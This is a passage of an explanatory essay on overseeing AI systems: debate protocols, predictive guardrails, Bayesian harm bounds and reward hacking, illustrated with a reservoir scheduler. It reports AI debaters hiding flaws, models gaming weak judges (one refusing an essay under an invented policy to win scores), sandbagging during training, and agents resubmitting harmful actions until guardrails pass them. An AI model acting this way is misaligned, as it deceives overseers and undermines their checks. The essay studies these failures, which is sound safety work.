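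*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is called an obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing what divides it. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a divisor. Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but finding out which would take an impractical amount of computing. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again, and Bob will almost certainly end up disputing a true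 claim.

An argument about the reservoir could have the same form. Experience at similar dams might make it nearly certain that the new schedule will destroy some nests. Alice goes through 200 gravel beds and says the nests on each will survive. Bob has good reason to think some of those statements are false, but he can't say which before the spring.

Prover-estimator debate lets Bob dispute Alice's claim without finding the flaw in it. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false, but neither AI can tell which. Bob gives each part a probability of 0.9 and adds that one of them must be false, so Alice's overall claim fails. Alice then has to choose a part and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If Alice is right, it earns a reward proportional to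 Bob's error. But Alice will usually pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 0.1, so it has little to gain from hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with computing effort not much greater than Alice's. Their bound on that effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts Alice splits a claim into at each stage. This factor is 512 for three parts and over a billion for ten, so Alice can only use a few parts at a time.

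They also proved that an honest Alice can beat any Bob, but only if it can answer all the parts itself and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part's answer changes with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do, then $\rho$ is 4. If an argument has ten parts and fails when any one of them does, $\rho$ is 10. (The last three of the paper's six authors found an error in how an earlier version defined stability, and corrected it.)

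The case for a release schedule often has this more fragile form, because the schedule is safe only if it is safe for the fish, the farms, the riverbanks and the town. If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects Alice's claim, even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That would be true if Alice were defending the new schedule, but the protocol would also reject a correct warning that depends on a delicate chain of causes.

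Prover-estimator debate therefore makes progress on hidden flaws, but it does not solve the problem of random weather. Bob's probabilities represent uncertainty about statements that are already true or false, and the proof assumes that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question.

### Experiments with debate

Irving and colleagues ran a small first test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. In the debate, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, but only 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

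Later experiments used written arguments, and their results up to 2024 were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a text they could not read, and found that debates between people helped them more than a single human adviser did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models could also help weaker judges in this setting. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden text, debate did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer directly.

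This suggests that much of the early benefit came from debaters quoting passages the judge had not seen. Such quotes could still help a manager who hasn't read a thousand-page survey of the river. But the early results are weaker evidence that debate helps when the judge has all the documents and the disagreement is about what will happen next.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people who already had strong opinions. 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer.

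Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was about 5 points, which could have been chance. Some of the gap arose because the adviser argued for the wrong side half the time, which made it easier to beat. But among people with mainstream views, debate also led to fewer switches from right to wrong answers, which happened in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of adviser sessions.

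Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that most people know little about, and made sure that about half of their judges started with a false belief. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%. The debate group started below that, so part of its gain could have come from people becoming less sure of a mistaken belief. Groups reached 65.3% when the researchers weighted some judges' votes more than others'.

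AI judges benefited less reliably. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model debated and the weaker one judged. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them.

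Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single criticism, as in recursive reward modelling. Their judges could test an objection to a program by working through an example. Someone judging a debate about the reservoir could check page 212 of the survey but not a claim about how many fish will hatch.

None of the debaters in these experiments were trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked about 2 points higher and stayed there.

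That is encouraging because it shows an opponent protecting a weak judge during training. But in early runs the critic's objections grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a word limit of at most 150, and thought debate training would probably lead to such exploitation of the judge by default. The drawback of a limit is that explaining why a slow decline in one species matters to farmers may take more than 150 words.

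### Winning with rhetoric

People have weaknesses of their own as judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway them. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models argue over which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the 68 dialogues, one side used one of four techniques:

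- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with what they heard first
- logical fallacies
- impressive jargon
- extra length

Each of the 369 participants read one dialogue and named the culprit. The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A judge who would otherwise have been undecided would favour that side about 59% of the time. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of them works.

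The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average attempt at manipulation, because Liu and colleagues used only dialogues that had already worked on at least one model. They first tried each manipulated dialogue on six language models, kept it only if it swayed at least one and pushed none the other way, and rewrote those that failed. That is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, and an AI trained to win would also keep what works.

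The opponent also had no chance to respond to the tricks, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. Irving and colleagues were relying on replies such as "that argument is a fallacy" or "those long words add nothing". The study shows that rhetoric can sway people who read a debate, but not that it would still sway them if the opponent were trained to expose it.

Such an opponent might well make a difference. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time, though those who identified it may just have been more careful readers. The order of speeches had an even larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A company could deal with that fairly easily by showing half of its judges the debate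 in the opposite order.

### Acting without a debate

A common objection is that an agent can't stop for a debate before every action. The reservoir scheduler could, since it makes one plan a night, but an agent that makes hundreds of changes an hour could not. Irving and colleagues replied that the debates are needed only in training. During training, each action gets its own debate, and the agent learns to choose actions it could defend, so it can act without a debate once it is in use.

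This answers the practical objection but relies on the agent behaving in use as it did in training. For example, a scheduler trained through debates about ordinary years may later have to plan for a drought. Later proposals keep some checking while the system is in use. In doubly-efficient debate, the two AIs still debate at that stage, but without a human judge, and people trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

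Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, would continue the training itself while the system is in use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. A developer would have to show that:

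1. the AI has become good at the debate game
2. an AI that is good at the game gives honest answers in all but a small share of cases
3. continued training keeps that share small while the AI is in use
4. the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Each of these is hard to establish. The first fails if the AI deliberately avoids some strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues said nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second requires human judges who usually reward the right answer and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues did not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

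The fourth condition is a particular problem for wider impacts. If 1% of the scheduler's nightly decisions were bad, there would be three or four bad nights a year. That might be acceptable if a bad night only wasted some water, but not if one came just before a storm when the reservoir was already full.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Buhl and colleagues also left out any question that involves a value judgement. Irving and colleagues had similar doubts, noting that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where people may not give up a mistaken first reaction.

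Alice and Bob may disagree about a fact, such as whether the gravel will dry out if the flow drops below 20 cubic metres a second. They can narrow that dispute down to the height of one gravel bed, which somebody can measure. They may also disagree about values, such as whether an extra $2 million a year is worth the loss of the fishery. Halving that dispute would never produce a step that the judge could check, because Alice and Bob may already agree on every number.

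Doubly-efficient debate covers such questions in theory, because it defines the right answer by what human judges would say. But that answer depends on who the judges are. If 80% of the company's managers and 10% of the farmers would accept the loss, the probability Alice states can be correct for one group and badly wrong for the other.

Debate can still help with disagreements about values, since many of them depend partly on facts. A manager who thinks the farmers face a minor inconvenience might reconsider if Bob shows that a week without water in July would kill the crop. The company could use debates to establish what each group stands to gain or lose, and leave the weighing to a process that gives those groups a say.

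Somebody also has to choose the question. If the company asks which schedule earns the most within the terms of its licence, the farmers' losses don't affect the answer, so neither Alice nor Bob gains anything by mentioning them.

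## Blocking or revising an action because of a forecast

An objection to a release schedule, however well argued, does nothing for the river unless it changes what the scheduler does. A predictive guardrail makes that connection automatically, by checking each action before it happens:

1. The acting system proposes an action, such as tonight's release.
2. A world model, which predicts what state will follow from a given state and action, forecasts the result. In recent systems this is usually a language model that writes its forecast in words.
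3. The guardrail compares the forecast with a policy, such as "keep the spawning beds under water from October to March", and gives the action a risk score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail sends it back with reasons, and the acting system proposes something else.

A permission check can stop a gate movement that breaks the licence. A predictive guardrail could also stop a movement that the licence allows, if the forecast shows that it would cause a breach of another rule a week later.

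### An upgrade that breaks other services

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their main example is an agent setting up a project in the programming language Python. The safe method is to create a virtual environment, an isolated copy of Python for that project. If the instructions don't mention one, a weak agent may change the version of Python that the whole system uses. The project then runs, but package managers and critical services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

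A reactive guardrail, which looks only at the current state and the proposed action, would probably allow the change because it fixes the immediate problem. SafePred gives a language model the current screen and the proposed action, along with the user's task, the safety policies, the last few steps and the agent's plan. The model then writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any irreversible obstacles. The long-term forecast does not work through the later steps one at a time, as an event graph does, because Chen and colleagues thought such sequences too unreliable.

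The same model lists the policies that the predicted results would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is over the threshold, the agent receives an explanation of the risk and a suggestion for avoiding it, then revises its next action and its overall plan. In the Python case, the advice might be to leave the system's version alone and create a virtual environment.

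Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the forecaster. On 100 desktop tasks, the share of runs that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%, and the share that completed the task rose from 22% to 35%. On web tasks where attackers had planted instructions for the agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. Guardrails don't usually improve both. The advice seems to be the reason, since an agent that learns what to do instead can continue the task. On the desktop tasks, the agent took about three times as long and used nearly twice as many tokens (units of text).

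The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the desktop tasks as carrying a long-term risk, such as leaving a password in plain text. The agent complied on 41 of these without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. It also complied on all 44 when general safety instructions were added to its prompt, but then it completed only one task. *SafePred* gives a completion rate of 35% for the long-term tasks, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Removing the long-term forecast returned compliance to about 93%, so the forecast may well have helped, but the difference was only three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that existing tests focus on immediate violations and don't represent harm that builds up over time.

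SafePred's long-term forecast is also mainly about the user's own task. Holding water back until the evening helps raise revenue, which is the task, so the guardrail would flag it only if one of its policies covered the spawning beds. Without such a policy, even an accurate forecast that the beds would dry out would produce a low risk score.

### Optional and enforced forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the parts of this kind of guardrail separately to see which had an effect. They ran four agents in three ways: without forecasts, with forecasts that the agent could request and ignore, and with an enforced check that could block an action until the agent revised it. Each model acted as both agent and forecaster.

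The digital tasks were office workflows with limits on which tools, files and information the agent could use. The safety score started at 100 and fell with each breach of those limits. The completion score gave partial credit.

| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
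| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforcement made all four agents safer on these tasks, but its effect on task completion varied. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety rose 5.8 points and its completion fell 4.7, while Gemini-3.7-Flash had a smaller safety gain but no drop in completion. Average token use was about 6.3 times as high as without forecasts, because the guardrail called the forecaster repeatedly and the agent had to keep revising.

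In simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, enforcement clearly helped only one agent. The share of Gemini-3.7-Flash's runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. For GLM-5.3-Flash it fell from 28.3% to 21.2%, and for the other two agents it fell by less than two percentage points.

Optional forecasts did little good, partly because agents often didn't request them. On the digital tasks, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but Zhao and colleagues counted at most 20% of the recorded cases as changes from an unsafe action to a safe one. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast.

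A favourable forecast may make an agent less careful. One agent had drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing it would be irreversible. The forecaster rated the risk as zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Optional forecasts lowered Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by 3.4 points, and the score also fell when a different model supplied the forecasts. One case can't explain why the score fell.

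### Missing the risks a few steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They stopped recorded runs partway through and asked seven models whether the next action and each later one would be risky, up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks. They then checked the forecasts against the rest of each recording.

For a guardrail, the important measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster flags. Overall accuracy can be high even when recall is poor. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a forecaster flags 4 of those 10 and raises no false alarms. It is right about 94 actions, but its recall is only 40%.

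For several models, accuracy stayed fairly steady at longer horizons while recall dropped sharply after the first action. These models also became worse at identifying which rule the agent would break. However, Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it was asked directly about a later step, and some household results recovered at the longest horizon.

Forecasting is difficult partly because the forecaster has to predict the agent's actions as well as its surroundings. It cannot foresee that an agent will publish private data three actions from now without foreseeing that the agent will publish something. An evaluator for the reservoir would have an easier task if the scheduler committed to a full week's releases in advance, because it would not have to predict them. But even the longest of these forecasts looked only six actions ahead, all within a single task, and the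 effects on fish would continue long after the last gate had moved.

### Safe because nothing happens

In another test, Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts, so that when the forecaster predicted a violation, the guardrail received a prediction that the action was fine, and vice versa. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with genuine forecasts, while its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

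This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed guardrail blocks most of what the agent tries to do and leaves it few chances to break rules. A guardrail could get a similar safety score on the reservoir by never letting the scheduler move a gate, so a safety score means little without a completion score. Even the two scores together would not measure what happens to the river when the gates stay shut.

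Replacing the forecaster's explanation with irrelevant text, while keeping its verdict on whether the action was risky, raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety by 3.5 points and lowered its task completion by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that safety gains need not come from the content of the forecast. That is fair for the explanation, but the verdict was still genuine and could block actions. The result fits the idea that blocking provides much of the safety, while a good explanation helps the agent find another way to finish the task.

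Better information about the next step didn't reliably solve the problem either. In one version, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result instead of a forecast. Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score was 10 points higher than with ordinary forecasts, but the other two agents tested did slightly worse. Running one action doesn't show what the agent will do afterwards.

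In one household run, the loop failed even after a correct warning. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator, so the agent proposed pouring again. The forecaster then gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

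Sending actions back for revision gives a harmful one more chances to get through. If a forecaster misses 20% of harmful proposals, and its errors are independent, then an agent that makes three harmful proposals in a row has a

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

chance of getting one accepted. A guardrail could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by refusing to lower its score for a repeated action unless something relevant has changed.

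### Agents that misuse a good simulator

Poor forecasts can't be the only reason agents fail to benefit from forecasting. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out moves in an exact copy of their environment before making them. The tasks, which included navigation, a box-pushing puzzle and controlling a robot arm, did not involve safety, so they tested only whether agents could use foresight. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two.

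One model used the simulator in 7% of tasks, and another used it in nearly all of them without doing better as a result. On a separate set of questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator, several models used it less than 1% of the time. Requiring agents to simulate before they acted lowered average performance on all four agent tasks.

Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. The agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, when comparing several options would have been more useful. In the text game that Chen and Chen studied, by contrast, notes on the true outcomes helped agents choose, perhaps because the notes covered every option and the agents didn't have to decide what to simulate. A guardrail for the reservoir could also spare the agent that decision by forecasting five different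 schedules and showing the results side by side. The models that Qian and colleagues tested were no newer than GPT-5, and current ones may use a simulator better.

### A bound on the probability of harm

SafePred's forecaster gives one opinion about what will happen. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked what a guardrail should do when several theories of the world fit the evidence and nobody knows which is true. Suppose there are three theories about how quickly the spawning gravel drains:

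| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance that tonight's release kills the eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drainage | 70% | 1% |
| Moderate drainage | 25% | 4% |
| Fast drainage | 5% | 60% |

Weighting each theory by its probability gives an average risk of 4.7%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the release. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues proposed using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible:

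$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau)$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $T_\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories. When theories are ranked from most to least probable, a theory belongs to $T_\alpha$ if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set excludes fast drainage because its 5% probability is less than a tenth of the combined 100%, and the bound is 4%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the set includes fast drainage, the bound is 60%, and the guardrail stops the release.

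Bengio and colleagues proved that the inequality holds at every step, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, as long as

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\tau^*)$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. If that was 20%, and the company wanted the bound to hold with 95% probability, then $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. In practice nobody knows $P(\tau^*)$, so the company would have to guess a safe value.

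The proof allows observations to depend on each other, as when each day's river level depends on the day before. But the true theory must be on the list from the start. If young fish die because they get stranded, and every theory on the list is about eggs, the bound could be far too low. The proof also assumes that someone can calculate the probabilities of all the theories exactly and has defined harm as something the theories can predict.

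This approach offers some protection against a misleading gauge. While the gauge works, the theories "the gravel is dry" and "the gauge reads dry" fit the data equally well, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set. If the gravel theory counts interfering with the gauge as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to interfere.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game. On each turn, an agent chose one of ten options to earn a reward, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 theories about how the rewards worked, few enough to calculate every probability. A very small $\alpha$ made the guardrail reject almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little, while a large one let through many dangerous actions. With values in between, the guardrail performed sometimes a little better and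 sometimes a little worse than one that used the average risk. The test therefore gives clearer evidence that caution reduces rewards than that the bound has any practical advantage.

### An AI trained only to predict

The bound needs an honest source of probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety policy, and reject the action if that probability was too high. This accounts for both vagueness in a rule such as "do not harm the fishery" and uncertainty about the river.

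*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The training data would separate facts from claims. For example, "The schedule is safe for fish" would appear as "the company's website claimed that the schedule is safe for fish", and the system would have to work out whether the claim was true. Training would reward the system for explaining the data and never for what happened after someone used its answers, so that it had no incentive to distort a forecast to bring about a result.

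The guardrail compares the harm expected if it releases an output with the harm expected if it withholds it. This is the kind of causal comparison that a forecast of the fish population alone leaves out. It blocks the output if

$$\text{logit}\,P(H \mid do(\text{release})) - \text{logit}\,P(H \mid do(\text{withhold})) \ge \alpha$$

Here $H$ is the harm that the designers want to prevent, $\text{logit}\,p$ means $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and $\alpha$ is now the guardrail's threshold. On this scale, an increase from 1% to 3% counts as 1.12, while an increase from 30% to 32% counts as only 0.09, although both add two cases of harm per hundred. The rule is therefore strictest about actions that make unlikely disasters more likely. It also relies on withholding an action being the cautious choice, so the dam would need a safe default schedule, as it would with an impact measure.

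Bengio and colleagues then proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of $H$ beyond an accepted level even behind the guardrail:

$$\Pr[\text{dangerous predictor}] \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar training scores, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training made dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces one would be at most one in a million.

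The algebra is simple, but showing that the two numbers are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argued that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors in the same direction. For example, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns per person to let a chatbot gradually damage the mental health of 100 people. They acknowledged that nobody can calculate either number directly, and that a search for dangerous predictors could disprove the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but could not prove it.

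That argument is about a predictor that systematically misleads people. It doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data, which is the more obvious danger at the reservoir. One wrong estimate of how fast the gravel drains could lead to the loss of a season's eggs, even without any coordination between errors.

The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to future work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, still describes the system as one that researchers are building. LawZero, the organisation that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, listed no test of the guardrail on its research page in late November, but the page was incomplete, since it also omitted the 2026 paper.

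### What a guarantee would require

The 2024 bound is part of a wider programme that Dalrymple and colleagues named "guaranteed safe AI". Bengio and colleagues describe such a system as having a world model, a specification of unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks whether an action or a whole strategy could violate the specification. For the reservoir, the world model might be a set of equations for the water level under every storm up to a certain size, and the specification could be that water never goes over the top of the dam. The verifier would have to prove that a schedule meets this condition in every storm the model covers.

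SafePred has rough equivalents of all three in its language model, its written policies and its threshold. But the same language model makes the forecast and decides whether the predicted outcome breaks a policy, so the result is an informed judgment with no guarantee. The Bayesian approach comes closer to offering a guarantee, though only a probabilistic one. It replaces a single world model with many weighted theories, and it checks each action as it comes up because nobody could test every possible situation in advance.

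Any such guarantee covers only what the model and the specification cover. A proof that water will stay below the top of the dam would be extremely valuable to the town, and it looks achievable because engineers already model reservoirs with equations. But that proof would not cover the fish. Protecting them in the same way would also require a trustworthy model of how they respond to changing flows and a precise definition of an unacceptable loss. Bengio and colleagues considered it an open question whether the programme as a whole could succeed.

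### Where to set the threshold

Without a proof, the company has to choose how much predicted risk it will accept. Harmful actions are usually rare, so most of the actions that even a fairly accurate guardrail stops are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and that the guardrail stops 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. It stops 8 harmful actions, misses 2, and also stops about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one stop in seven is justified. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, about one stop in 600 would be justified.

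These error rates are not especially pessimistic. On recorded steps from web tasks, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones.

Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $L$ the net loss avoided by stopping a harmful action, and $D$ the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping the action is worthwhile on average if

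$$pL > (1 - p)D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{D}{D + L}$$

The new schedule earns an extra $2 million a year, or about $5,500 a night, so falling back on the old schedule for one night costs the company roughly that much. If a bad release would cost the fishery its annual income of $300,000, the threshold should be 5,500 / 305,500, or about 1.8%. For a flood that would do $50 million of damage, it should be about 0.01%. A single threshold for all kinds of harm would therefore either block the new schedule far too often over risks to the fishery or allow far too much flood risk.

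By the same formula, the threshold of 0.7 in the kettle example would make sense only if an unnecessary stop were more than twice as bad as the accident. The formula needs a probability, but SafePred's score represents how serious the predicted violations are. Before applying the formula, its users would have to find out how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful.

The same reasoning shows whether a stricter setting is worthwhile. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises recall from 80% to 95% but raises false alarms from 5% to 20%. Out of 1,000 actions, the guardrail catches an additional 1.5 harmful ones and stops about 149 additional harmless ones. At $5,500 a night, the extra stops cost about $817,000, so the change pays only if each harmful action does more than about $545,000 of damage. Having a biologist review each flagged release might cost $200 instead of $5,500,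 which would justify a much lower threshold.

The fishing families would bear the $300,000 loss, so if the company counted only its own losses in $L$, the guardrail would almost never stop a release to protect the fishery.

A threshold for single actions can also allow a large total risk. In the explosion game, even a guardrail that knew the true theory let the agent die often when it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because over 25 turns that can add up to

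$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$$

If the people below the dam would accept a 1% chance of a damaging flood each year, the limit for a single night is about 0.003%. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2026 that a guardrail could divide a total risk budget among its decisions. The scheduler could then take a slightly larger risk on one night if it took smaller ones on others.

With thresholds this low, forecasts must be accurate for very small probabilities, but the models that Lee and colleagues tested in simulated cities greatly overestimated how likely rare events were. A guardrail with that bias would stop many releases whose true risk was well below the threshold. For events that happen often, such as gravel drying out, the company could correct the bias by comparing a few months of forecasts with gauge readings. It could not do that for a flood that comes once in decades, so for such floods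 it would do better to use a hydraulic model and a fixed limit on how full the reservoir may be when a storm is approaching.

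## Training the acting AI on the evaluator's verdicts

A guardrail that wrongly approves one kind of release occasionally lets a bad one through. If the company also uses the guardrail's verdicts as rewards, each wrong approval trains the scheduler to propose more releases of that kind.

Suppose 5% of the scheduler's early proposals are good for the river and score 2 points. Another 1% damage the riverbanks in a way the evaluator overlooks, and score 3 because they earn more money. If each round of training makes a kind of schedule more common in proportion to its score, the harmful kind outnumbers the good kind by more than eleven to one after ten rounds ($1 \times 3^{10} = 59{,}049$ against $5 \times 2^{10} = 5{,}120$). This happens without the evaluator getting any worse, and the average score goes up.

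### Learning the evaluator's mistakes

Leike and colleagues reproduced an early example from Atari games. Researchers froze a reward model that had learned from human feedback and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game plummeted. Leike and colleagues suggested collecting human feedback throughout training, so that people could penalize each new trick as it appeared. That should work for a game, where anyone can see that the agent is playing badly, but it is harder to recognize a trick in a schedule that slowly undermines a riverbank.

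Language models exploit AI judges in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the models eventually received a 9 from them, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

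When the judges reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose too, but Liu and colleagues read one trained model's outputs and found that it had learned to fool the large model as well. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the trained model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, this small model beat the reference system about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

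Liu and colleagues rewrote the large model's instructions to warn it about the trick, but the trick still worked. An ordinary accuracy test would also have given little warning, because before anyone trained a model against them, the best judges with and without reasoning agreed with the large model almost equally well (0.89 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A power company that checked its evaluator's verdicts against a second AI's could therefore be falsely reassured if the trick had worked on both models, unless somebody also read the schedules.

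A judge may have many flaws, and training won't necessarily find the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one it would find from a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

A trick that fools the evaluator earns about $N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$ rewards in each round of training, where $N$ is the number of attempts, $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those that the evaluator wrongly accepts. Suppose the scheduler proposes 256 schedules a round. The evaluator wrongly approves 60% of schedules that strand young fish, but only one schedule in 1,000 does so, so they earn about 0.15 rewards a round. It wrongly approves only 20% of schedules that damage the banks, but one in 20 does so, so they earn 2.56 rewards a round. The scheduler would probably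 learn to damage the banks before it learned to strand fish.

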